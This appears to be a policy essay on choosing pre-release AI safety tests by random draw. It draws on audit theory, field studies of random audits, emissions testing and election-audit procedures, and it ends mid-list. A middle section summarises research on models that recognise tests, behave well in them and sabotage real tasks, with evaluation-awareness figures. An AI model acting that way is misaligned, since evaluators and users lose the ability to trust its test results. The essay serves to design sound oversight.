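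When the company in the simulation knew which four rounds the auditor had drawn, it reported honestly in those and inflated its reports in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it in 30 runs. When it knew only how the auditor would make the draw, the auditor caught it in all 30. A company that inflated every report went an average of 1.3 rounds before it was caught, compared with 2.1 for a company that guessed which four rounds would be drawn and reported honestly in those.

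The false-pass formula accounts for most of this. A company that is honest in four rounds out of 12 escapes only if all four audits fall on those rounds, which has a probability of 1/495. An auditor would therefore catch the guesser in all 30 runs about 94% of the time, so the perfect detection rate follows from the set-up more than from anything about companies. The data are synthetic and the companies have no payoffs, so the simulation can't show what a company would find worthwhile. Burnat and Davidson also tried only two simple ways of cheating without knowledge of the schedule. Detection did not reduce the cheating, because the simulated companies don't change their behaviour when an auditor catches them.

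A fairly narrow but useful lesson carries over to pre-release tests. The auditor can publish the menu of tests and their odds, but the developer should not learn which test was drawn while it can still change the model. Keeping the result from the developer until then depends mostly on how the auditor carries out the draw.

Another simulated strategy got past every audit schedule fixed in advance, whether random or regular. The company based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, which widened the auditor's tolerance to about 0.10, enough to hide the 0.05 of inflation. A rule that flagged any report with fewer than 500 cases caught this at the first audit, but it would also flag a company that honestly had few cases to report. The expert protocol in version A has the same weakness, since choosing it by a fair draw does not make its 100 attempts more informative.

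### How a developer responds to the odds

Several models of auditing are Stackelberg games, in which one side commits first and the other responds. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) deals with organisations, such as hospitals and banks, that check who has been looking at personal records. It extends an earlier model in which the organisation's best strategy against a single adversary is to randomise its audits. The 2014 version allows for several auditors who can each check only some of the targets, such as managers who review only their own staff. Red teams have the same limitation, since chemists can't run a hacking protocol. A single draw from all the tests may pick one that nobody available can carry out, so it may be better to draw separately within each speciality.

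*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an auditor who commits to a probability of auditing each possible report, and several agents with different interests who respond. The probabilities change the agents' incentives and so affect what they report. A lottery over test protocols would similarly affect where a developer directs its repair work.

In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model where that work might go. An auditor monitors several kinds of harm through statistics with noise added to protect people's privacy, and divides its follow-up effort among them. The developer sees how the effort is divided and focuses its repairs on the harms the auditor is most likely to detect. Their worked example has three kinds of harm, each starting at 1. When the auditor divides its effort equally, the developer reduces each to about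 0.84. When the auditor concentrates on the first, the developer reduces it to 0.69 and the other two only to 0.95. Concentrating the effort therefore raises the unweighted total slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59, but lowers the weighted total from 4.19 to 3.97, because the example treats the first kind as three times as important as either of the others.

They also prove that uneven attention can do damage. Suppose two kinds of harm start out equal and cost the same to repair, and the developer spends its whole repair budget. If the audit detects one kind better than the other, the developer's response leaves more undetected harm than an even split of repairs would, as long as undetected harm matters at least as much in the less visible kind. Outside such conditions, uneven attention can increase or reduce undetected harm, and they give a counterexample to the natural rule of auditing in proportion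 to harm.

The same reasoning applies to a lottery, though their auditor doesn't use one. A protocol with a 2% chance of selection gives the developer little reason to fix what it would find. Equal odds can create the same problem when most of the protocols test for the same risk. If five of six protocols test for help with hacking and one tests conversations about self-harm, a fair die is five times as likely to select a hacking test, and a developer who prepares for the average draw will divide its effort in the same ratio.

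These models assume that the developer knows the odds and responds to them perfectly, and Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that they have no evidence that real developers do. Field experiments on random audits in other areas come closer to testing that assumption.

### What a draw cannot fix

A short menu is easy to prepare for. The developer in version B can train its model against protocols 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and each success moves the hazardous model one column to the right in the table of false passes. With three draws, the model's chance of passing rises from 1/20 to 1/5, then to 1/2, and finally to 1. Unless the training has removed the hazard itself, none of the six tests can then detect it. Preparing for every protocol takes more work as the menu grows, so the protection depends as much on the menu's length and variety as on the random draw. Truong and colleagues find that a developer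 does best by training for the average task, which is reassuring only if the tasks cover the real risks.

A draw also cannot find a hazard that no protocol on the menu would catch. Here h is zero, and the formula gives a false-pass probability of 1 for any number of draws, including all six. Likewise, if the two-protocol game has a third hazard that neither A nor B detects, the guarantee drops from 0.5 to zero. The only remedy is to devise a better protocol, and the developer may not know the hazard exists.

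The model itself may also respond to testing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it detects no sabotage, uses it 10,000 times. If a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend, sabotages 1% of its tasks whatever the circumstances, it has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing every test. A clean result is then very reassuring.

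The reassurance disappears if the model can tell tests from real use, because it can then behave well in every test and sabotage the real work. If it can't tell them apart, it has to risk failing a test in order to sabotage real tasks. In the simplest case, it gains equally from each act of sabotage after release and gains nothing from good behaviour or from being withheld. Its best rate of sabotage is then about one task in 1,000, which gives it about a 37% chance of passing all the tests. If it passes, it sabotages about ten of the 10,000 real tasks. The model doesn't need real intentions for this to apply, as long as it behaves as if it were calculating.

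Kovařík and colleagues also consider a model that only occasionally sees an unmistakable sign of whether it is being tested or in real use. If signs of real use are common enough, the model's best strategy is to behave well until it sees one. It then passes every test, so further draws from the menu add no information. A lottery keeps the developer from knowing which protocol is coming, but it doesn't make that protocol look any more like ordinary work.

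Recent models respond to signs of testing, though not all in the same direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that internally recognising a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In a small and tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7% when a line was added to the task saying that it was in a benchmark. But all six models studied in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, and telling them that they were being tested made no significant difference.

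## Where has random selection been tried, and did it work?

Random audits have reduced theft and false reporting in large field studies, but in one of them random inspections did worse than those that informed inspectors chose themselves. These studies used lots to decide whom to audit, who should do the auditing, or which items to check. None chose the test procedure by lot, as an auditor with several red-team protocols would. European regulators came closer when they considered randomising car emissions tests, and some AI schemes already include more limited draws.

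### Drawing whom to audit

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. In 283 of them, officials learned before construction that government auditors would certainly examine the project. The other 325 kept the usual audit chance of about 4%. Olken randomised by subdistrict so that officials in the comparison villages would not expect auditors in a neighbouring village to visit theirs too.

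To estimate how much money had gone missing, engineers dug ten sample holes in each finished road, worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and priced the materials and labour. They also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft. The gap between reported and estimated spending averaged 27.7% in the comparison villages and 19.2% in those expecting an audit, a difference of 8.5 percentage points.

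That result for the roads alone is somewhat uncertain. Its p-value is 0.058, and the difference shrinks to 4.8 points in one version of the analysis, which in effect discards about a quarter of the areas. When Olken added related works such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference was about nine points in every version.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, and engineers measured the roads before the final audits, so those audits could not have affected the measurements. But these villages knew for certain that auditors were coming, so the experiment doesn't test whether unpredictability helps. It does show that officials respond to a higher chance of detection, as the theory of random audits assumes.

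Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost 20% of spending was unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly faulty procedures and missing paperwork that could not support a prosecution. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% in villages whose head faced re-election within two years. Developers who risk only embarrassment in a report may likewise respond less than those who risk losing a release.

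In 2003 Brazil's federal audit office began selecting municipalities by public lottery, held alongside the national lottery, and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. A municipality's chance of selection averaged 1.3% per lottery, but over a mayor's term it ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

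*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities on their first audit with municipalities that the lottery had also selected before. Auditors found about 8% less corruption in the places with an earlier audit. Both groups faced the same odds of being drawn again, so the 8% is the effect of having experienced an audit. The lottery's full effect, compared with having no lottery, could be larger, but this comparison doesn't measure it.

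Mayors also seem to have learned from audits of neighbouring municipalities. In places with local media, each additional neighbour audited reduced corruption by 7.5%. An audit raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%, and in a model that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, fear of such action explained 72% of the fall in corruption. They found no reduction in ordinary mismanagement, such as badly completed documents. Random audits may therefore deter deliberate misconduct without improving competence, and many AI safety failures are probably failures of competence.

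A separate Brazilian experiment comes closer to testing the lottery itself. In May 2009 the audit office told 120 municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for an audit in a year's time. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, estimate that this raised the annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, and the share of audited money involved in procurement corruption fell by about 10. Officials changed their behaviour without knowing whether they would be drawn. The higher risk had no detectable effect on the quality of health services, as measured by user surveys.

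The Brazilian programme also has a second draw, which resembles a draw between protocols. Once a municipality has been selected, the audit office randomly selects inspection orders, each naming a project to check, such as the construction of a school or a purchase of medicine. The auditors cannot choose other projects. If they find clear evidence of corruption elsewhere, they have to ask headquarters, which may issue a new order. Since August 2005, larger municipalities have had audits only in a few sectors, also picked at random. In one lottery these were social assistance, crime prevention and industrial policy. A mayor therefore could not know in advance which accounts the auditors would check. But no comparison group had inspectors who chose the projects themselves, so the studies can't show how much this second draw contributed.

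### Drawing the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors, much as an AI developer might hire an outside red team. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years.

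About half the plants kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the 20% chance but had no warning of the visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the engineers.

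Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. The engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Many of the auditors' figures fell suspiciously close to the limit, as the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the permitted level shows:

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
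| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the new one. This makes it unlikely that false reports fell only because the new system attracted more honest firms.

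In response, the plants' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back, though the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The size of the fall depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

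The trial introduced all the changes at once, so we don't know how much of this came from drawing the auditor by lot. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant could pay a randomly assigned auditor on the side if there were no re-checks, and an auditor might not take the readings at all if the fee didn't cover the work. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than it cost to do one properly, while the trial paid 45,000. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself, since the pollution levels they reported jumped when it began, but that comparison was not randomised.

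The trial is evidence for assigning outside testers independently of the developer. It is weaker evidence for drawing protocols by lot, because every auditor measured the same pollutants by the same methods. The regulator acted on the results. 3ie, which supported the trial, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that Gujarat's revised scheme of January 2015 provided for random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic experts.

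### When informed inspectors did better

The best evidence against leaving choices to chance comes from another experiment by the same four economists with the same regulator. Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors to plants. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for some plants and required the extra visits to be random, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

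The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When free to choose, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Unlike the difference in violators found, the factor of three depends on the researchers' model.

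The Gujarat experiments suggest that it matters whose choice the lottery replaces. Plants had an interest in choosing lenient auditors, so taking that choice away improved the reports. The regulator, however, wanted to find pollution when it chose which plants to visit. Duflo and colleagues point out that its information was poor, but its choices still beat a random draw by a wide margin.

An auditor of AI models can keep some of this advantage by choosing one protocol deliberately and drawing the rest by lot. Suppose that in version B the auditor can run only three of the six protocols, and has heard that the model's predecessor failed protocol 2. If protocol 2 is the only one that would catch the hazard, drawing all three by lot gives a 50% chance of a false pass. Always running protocol 2 and drawing two of the other five reduces that chance to zero.

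Reserving a place for protocol 2 weakens the search for other hazards. If a hazard would show up only in protocols 1 and 3, drawing all three protocols at random gives a false pass 20% of the time. Including protocol 2 automatically and drawing only the other two raises that to 30%. This seems reasonable if the tip about the predecessor is good, but not if the developer supplied the tip and has already repaired that fault.

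### Misconduct that moves out of view

As a side effect, the Indonesian audits increased the hiring of relatives. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project head became about 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials about eight points more likely. On average, 30% of households had such work. The auditors examined the accounts and the construction site, but not whether workers were related to the people running the project. Olken suggests that officials may have replaced stolen money with jobs for their families. Officials could also have hired relatives because they trusted them to build a better road, and the evidence against this explanation is only suggestive.

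Chile's procurement audits are a clearer warning about menus whose tests are not equally demanding. Officials can buy goods through competitive auctions or by contracting directly with a supplier. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, in *Distortion by Audit: Evidence from Public Procurement*, found that auditors made more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract, and detected twice as many infractions. The audits were meant to enforce the procurement rules, but audited officials went on to use fewer auctions, the method those rules favoured. Competition between suppliers fell, and there were signs that prices rose.

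Something similar could happen if the menu for an AI model depended on how the developer described the release. If a full commercial release faced six demanding protocols and a "research preview" faced three light ones, the developer would have an incentive to call the release a research preview. A fair draw from the shorter menu would not prevent this. The auditor would need to base the menu on what people can do with the model, and to watch for risks that no test on it covers.

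### Random test cycles for cars

Emissions testing is the closest parallel, because regulators there also had to decide how to vary the test. For decades, European regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, and every car followed the same pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. Manufacturers knew exactly when the car would accelerate, cruise and stop, and could tune the engine for those moments.

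Volkswagen went further and built cars that could detect an emissions test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing a "defeat device", software that turns emission controls down outside tests, in about 482,000 diesel cars. The software detected tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. Outside the laboratory, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

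Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory.

European officials were already looking for a test that would be harder to prepare for. In 2013 the European Commission's research centre compared a laboratory test on rollers, with a new pattern of speeds assembled at random from short pieces of recorded driving, with a road test that measured emissions using portable equipment. The Commission chose the road test, which became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017. At first, cars were allowed to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because road measurements are less precise and to give manufacturers time to adapt.

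Using a random cycle is much like drawing a protocol from a menu. It would have stopped manufacturers from tuning an engine to one known pattern of speeds, and testers could still have repeated the drawn pattern on another car. It would have done much less against Volkswagen's software, which could detect that a car was in a laboratory because the steering wheel stays still on rollers, whatever speeds the tester picks.

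The road test addresses that problem directly by making the test more like normal use, but it is less controlled because traffic, weather and the driver all affect the result. Regulators chose it over random laboratory cycles, so the European experience can't show how well those cycles would have worked against manufacturers trying to beat them.

The AI equivalent of a road test would be to examine a random sample of a model's real work, perhaps during a limited release. This would help with models that behave differently when they notice a test, whereas choosing at random between obviously artificial protocols would not. But it would also expose some users to an untested model and reveal users' private data to testers, so it can supplement a pre-release test more easily than replace one.

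### Random draws in AI testing

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies submit their own results, which gives them a reason to bend the rules. The rules for its inference benchmark, which covers running trained models, allow up to two submissions to be audited each round. One is drawn at random, and the review committee can choose the other. This resembles the mix of chance and judgement that the Gujarat inspections support.

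The random draw first selects a company, then one of its submissions. A company with 50 submissions therefore has the same chance of an audit as a company with one. If 20 companies are eligible, each has a 5% chance, and each submission from the company with 50 has a 0.1% chance. A company that wanted to hide a dubious result could make an audit of it less likely by also submitting many honest ones.

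The rules also exclude from the random draw any system equivalent to one audited in the previous round. Similarly, the Brazilian programme did not allow a municipality to be drawn again until several lotteries had passed. Such rules spread audits around, but they also mean that those who have just been audited know they won't be drawn again for a while. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, that kind of knowledge let companies cheat undetected. An audit scheme can avoid this by keeping everyone in every draw, though it will sometimes audit the same system twice in a row.

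The MLPerf draw selects a submission to audit, and the auditor checks whether the company followed the rules. The benchmark tasks are the same for everyone, so a draw like this would not prevent a developer from preparing for a known safety test.

China's rules randomise part of the test content. Under the national standard for generative AI services, assessors draw questions at random from the provider's question bank. The standard took most of its approach from TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024. TC260-003 also requires a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, at least 96% of which must be acceptable.

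The draw of questions measures performance on the bank very accurately. Suppose a model would give unacceptable answers to 12% of a bank of 2,000 questions. An assessor who draws 1,000 of them has about a 99.6% chance of finding more than 100 failures, the most that the standard's 10% limit permits. But the provider builds the bank. If it leaves out the kinds of question that its model handles badly, the draw will still measure performance on the bank accurately but will miss those weaknesses. Monthly updates make the bank harder to memorise, but the provider still designs it.

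Both schemes show that random selection is practical in AI testing. Neither seems to have produced a published comparison of how companies behave with and without the draw, so it is unclear whether the draw has made anyone more honest.

### What carries over to a pre-release test

The Gujarat re-checks are probably the easiest part of this evidence to apply. Many of the errors in red-teaming come from grading. After any protocol, an independent tester could regrade a random 20% of the answers, and the grader would not know in advance which ones. In version A's automated protocol, for example, 2,000 attempts on the 3% model would produce 60 violations on average. A grader that misses 40% of real violations would report 36 of them, enough for a pass, and miss 24. A careful check of 400 random answers would find about five of the missed violations on average, and would have a more than 99% chance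 of finding at least one.

The evidence on deterrence applies less directly to AI developers. Mayors and plant managers chose whether to steal or pollute, and could stop if the risk of being caught rose. A developer may sincerely believe that a hazardous model is safe, so a higher chance of detection would give it no reason to act differently. A test chosen by lot can still catch the hazard, but the Brazilian and Indonesian results are little help in estimating how often it would.

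The number of draws also matters. Brazil held 40 lotteries and audited nearly 2,000 places, so mayors had many chances to learn that audits led to prosecutions. A leading AI developer makes far fewer major releases and might go through only a few draws a year, so it would have little experience from which to judge the risk. This is another reason to publish the odds. Publicity alone may not add much deterrence, though. When Avis and colleagues simulated giving every municipality news of its neighbours' audits, the effect was modest, because some mayors raised their estimate of the risk and others lowered theirs.

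The field researchers also had an independent measure of the truth, which AI auditors usually lack. Olken could dig up the road, and the engineers in Gujarat could measure the smoke again. Nobody can check in a comparable way whether a released model is hazardous, and a year without incident after release may mean only that nobody has found the weakness yet. A trial of random protocols could address this by using models with deliberately planted flaws. Some developers would prepare their models for a known protocol and others for a fair draw from a menu, and the testers would not know where the flaws were. Comparing the share of flaws caught in each group would directly measure what the draw adds.

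## How should the draw be carried out?

A fair die is not enough for a fair draw. A developer who can still change the model, the menu or the rules after seeing the roll can undo its effect. The procedure below therefore settles everything else first:

1. The auditor and the developer agree the menu. A protocol is eligible only if testers could start it the next day, with staff, tools and model access in place. The developer can object to a protocol, but the auditor decides.
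2. The auditor writes down each protocol's probability and release limit, how testers will grade and analyse the answers, and what happens if something goes wrong. The auditor then publishes a fingerprint of this document.
3. The developer freezes the model, and the auditor records a fingerprint of it.
4. The parties make the draw, at the time and by the method named in the document.
5. Testers run the drawn protocol exactly as written.
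6. The auditor publishes the result along with the menu and the draw.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The auditor can publish the fingerprint of a model or test plan without revealing its contents, and anyone who later receives the file can check that it is the original.

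### Freeze first, then draw

Suppose the parties in version B roll the die on Monday, but the developer does not have to hand over the model until Friday. If the die picks protocol 1, 2 or 3, the developer can spend the days in between training the model to pass it, so the hazardous model's chance of a false pass rises from 50% to 100%. If the model had been frozen before the roll, the developer would have had to prepare for all three protocols in advance.

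American election officials follow the same order in risk-limiting audits, which compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine count. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), counties upload their ballot records and the records' fingerprints by the tenth day after the election, and officials hold the draw on the thirteenth. In 2025, according to the Colorado Department of State, clerks finished counting on 14 November and the draw took place on 17 November. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten's *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* explains that the order matters because someone who can alter results after the draw knows which ones nobody will check.

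The fingerprint of an AI model has to cover its system prompt, filters and settings as well as its weights (the numbers that training produces). Otherwise, after the draw, the developer could add a filter for the drawn test without changing the weights.

Even a complete fingerprint shows only that a set of files has not changed. Someone also has to check that those files are producing the answers the testers receive, for example by calculating the fingerprint on the company's servers before and after the test. Testers who reach the model only over the internet can't do this. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. At the second, auditors should confirm that the tested system is the deployed one, but the paper places the best current practice at the first. Step 3 therefore requires more than most outside testers get today.

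### Dice, beacons and sealed numbers

Colorado officials give at least seven days' notice of a public meeting, then pick members of the audience at random to take turns rolling a ten-sided die. The digits from at least 20 rolls form a number called the seed, which a published program uses to select the ballots to check. Georgia uses much the same method, and in May 2026 twenty participants each rolled one digit (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*).

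An auditor could use such a seed to choose one of six protocols by dividing it by six and adding one to the remainder. The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives the seed 92657835917072365834, which leaves a remainder of 4 and would select protocol 5. But the last digit alone determines whether the remainder is odd or even, so one loaded die could rule out half the protocols. Dividing a fingerprint (hash) of the seed instead prevents this, because every digit then affects the result. For a single draw from six, an ordinary six-sided die is simpler.

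Watching the roll does not rule out cheating. Calandrino and colleagues point out that a skilled cheat can swap dice in plain sight or make one side slightly sticky. They propose that participants roll their own dice in private beforehand and bring the results in sealed envelopes. A computer combines all the numbers into a seed, and anyone can repeat the calculation. One honest participant is enough to make the result unpredictable, provided nobody else sees that person's numbers early.

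A public randomness beacon removes the need for a meeting. The beacon described in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* publishes a string of 512 random bits every minute. The operator signs each string and links it to earlier ones, which makes later tampering detectable. The main danger is that someone chooses the minute after seeing the strings. Someone who wanted protocol 5 would have about an 84% chance of finding at least one string that selects it among any ten consecutive strings.

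*A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) advises users to name the beacon and the exact time in advance, and to use noon unless they can give a good reason for another time. It also recommends combining the beacon's output with a fingerprint of the written plan, which makes it harder for a dishonest operator to steer the result. The plan should specify what happens if the beacon fails, which is unlikely but possible. CURBy, a beacon at the University of Colorado, produced its output in 99.7% of attempts over its first 40 days, according to Quantum Computing Report.

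In a commit-and-reveal exchange, the developer and the auditor make the random number between them, and neither has to trust the other. With six protocols it works like this:

1. Each side secretly picks a number from 0 to 5, preferably by rolling a die and subtracting one. Say the developer gets 4 and the auditor gets 5.
2. Each side writes a line containing its name, its number and a long random string, and publishes the fingerprint of that line.
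3. Once both fingerprints are public, each side reveals its line, and everyone checks it against the fingerprint.
4. They add the numbers, divide by six, take the remainder and add one. Here 4 + 5 = 9, the remainder is 3, and testers run protocol 4.

The developer's 4 gives it no control over the outcome, because each of the auditor's possible numbers leads to a different protocol:

| Auditor's number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
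|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol drawn | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the auditor's number is random, all six protocols are equally likely whatever the developer picked. The same is true the other way round.

There are only six possible numbers, so without the random string the developer could fingerprint every possible line, see which fingerprint matched the auditor's fingerprint, and choose its own number accordingly. Including names stops the developer from copying the auditor's fingerprint and then the revealed line, which would always make the sum even, so that only protocols 1, 3 and 5 could come up.

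The side that reveals last still has an advantage, because it can work out the result first. A developer that sees protocol 2 will be selected might claim to have lost its line. If the parties then start again, the hazardous model's chance of a false pass rises from 50% to 75%. The written rules should treat a developer's failure to reveal as a failed test, or require both sides to leave a sealed copy of their lines with a third party beforehand.

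The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | What outsiders can check later | Easiest way to cheat | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die rolled before witnesses | A recording of the roll | Load or swap the die | Several people roll their own dice |
| Public beacon | The signed output | Choose the minute afterwards | Name the beacon and time in advance |
| Commit-and-reveal | Both fingerprints and both lines | Refuse to reveal | Count refusal as a failed test |

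Commit-and-reveal protects the developer and the auditor from each other, but it does not protect the public if the two collude. Adding a third number solves this. It could come from a regulator, or from a beacon at a set time after both fingerprints are public. For a test that decides a major release, the two sealed numbers plus a beacon are probably the best choice, since they cost almost nothing and the draw is fair as long as one source is honest.

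### Odds, cores and multiple draws

Equal probabilities are easy to explain but can be expensive. Suppose protocol 1 costs $500,000 and the other five cost $50,000 each. A fair die gives an average cost of $125,000. If the auditor cuts the probability of protocol 1 to 5% and gives the others 19% each, the average falls to $72,500. Two ten-sided dice can produce these odds. Rolls of 00 to 04 select protocol 1, and each of the others gets 19 of the remaining 95 numbers.

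If only protocol 1 would catch a hazard, saving money this way cuts the chance of catching it from about 17% to 5%. Cost is therefore only one consideration, alongside how much each protocol adds to the guaranteed chance of detection. The auditor also needs $500,000 in reserve, however unlikely protocol 1 is to be drawn. Without that money, everyone involved would have a reason to find fault with a roll that selected protocol 1.

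Some tests are too important to leave to chance, so the auditor can make them compulsory and draw the others by lot. Colorado's election audits combine judgement and chance in a similar way. Officials choose which contests to audit, considering how close the results were and whether there is any cause for concern. In a general election, they must include at least one statewide contest. They then select the ballots at random.

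A developer will prepare for the core tests if it knows what they are. This does little harm when preparing for a test means fixing the problem. For example, if a dangerous request worked on the previous model, the new one should refuse it in any wording. Tests that a developer could pass by memorising the questions belong in the random part. The auditor should set the size of both parts before the draw, because otherwise the random part may shrink when time runs short.

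If the plan calls for two protocols, drawing them together is simplest. Six protocols make 15 pairs, so the auditor can number the pairs and divide the seed by 15 instead of six. Drawing one at a time is also fair if the plan states when to stop. Colorado's officials keep drawing ballots until the evidence meets a limit they published before the election, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. An auditor with no such rule could stop after the first pass because the launch date is close.

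### When testers cannot run the drawn protocol

Someone using a ten-sided die to choose among six protocols must re-roll a seven, eight, nine or zero, which favours none of the six. But letting people reject a valid result can bias the draw. Suppose the developer in version B can block any one protocol with an excuse, such as a server fault, and the auditor then draws from the other five. The developer blocks protocol 1, 2 or 3 if it comes up and accepts 4, 5 or 6. The chance of a false pass rises to 1/2 + (1/2 × 3/5), or 80%.

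The eligibility rule in step 1 should prevent most genuine problems. Testers can rehearse every protocol on an older model, which shows whether the tools work without revealing anything about the new one. For the remaining cases, the plan could include rules like these:

- If the developer causes the problem, the release waits until testers have run the drawn protocol.
- If the auditor or an outside event causes it, testers run the same protocol as soon as they can.
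- If the protocol has become permanently impossible, the same parties draw again from the rest of the menu, and the auditor reports both draws.
- Once testers have made a single attempt on the new model, nobody can ask for a re-roll.

The last rule is strict because early results can leak, and a request for a re-roll may then depend on how the model is doing. Someone who has seen no results should decide which rule applies. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports being strict with developers and recommends that, when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

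After a failed test, the developer may similarly make a trivial change, call the result a new model and ask for a new draw. In version B, the hazardous model would have a 75% chance of passing at least once in two draws and an 88% chance in three. To prevent this, the plan can require a changed model to pass both the protocol it failed and a newly drawn one. A model with only trivial changes would fail the old protocol again.

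### Who holds the die?

The auditor should run the draw but not control it alone, because an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to prefer an easy test. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that payment never depend on the result, but warns that this isn't enough if the auditor believes future work depends on favourable findings. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and audit firms should avoid relying heavily on any one client. In other industries, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. A specialist firm might struggle to stay below that level because so few companies build leading AI models.

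The proposal also calls for research into ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit. At its third level of assurance, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor, as in the Gujarat trial.

Developers have not agreed to give up the choice of test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes outside assessments as useful "in appropriate contexts" for confirming safety claims and supplementing expertise, which leaves the companies to judge which contexts those are. A regulator or a large customer could insist on a draw, but a voluntary draw requires the developer to be willing to accept the result.

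Some tests need a version of the model without its safeguards, which goes beyond the minimum access that *Frontier AI Auditing* sets (the system's answers, with generous query limits). If the auditor asks for that version just after the draw, the developer can guess which protocol was drawn. Before the draw, the developer should therefore provide everything that any protocol on the menu needs. This exposes more of the developer's technology than a single test would, so it needs stronger confidentiality.

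*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests secure test environments where auditors can examine the model but not copy it, and where the company can't observe or influence the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software for this with OpenMined, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Confidentiality agreements and working on company premises are more familiar alternatives, but the second makes it harder to hide the test from the company.

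The auditor also has to keep some material secret, because a protocol on biological weapons, for example, may contain questions and answers that nobody should publish. The AI Security Institute summarises a Canadian proposal under which evaluators state the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive material. For a lottery, the auditor could publish an outline of each protocol with the fingerprint of its full text, then let a regulator check the full text.

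Preparing several protocols and running only one also costs money. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at its first level might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors could spread the cost of preparation by reusing the same menu of protocols across many developers, but developers would gradually learn what was on it.

### Hiding which test is under way

A company that knows what an auditor is looking for can clean up only that part of its system. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public advertisement library. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements they found. The library looked cleaner to regulators without a systematic effort to remove scams.

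Freezing a model does not fully prevent this, because a dishonest developer could intercept the testers' questions and substitute better answers. Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the company doesn't learn which of its answers the auditor examines. They designed it to test whether automated decisions treat two groups of people equally, and it works as follows:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases.
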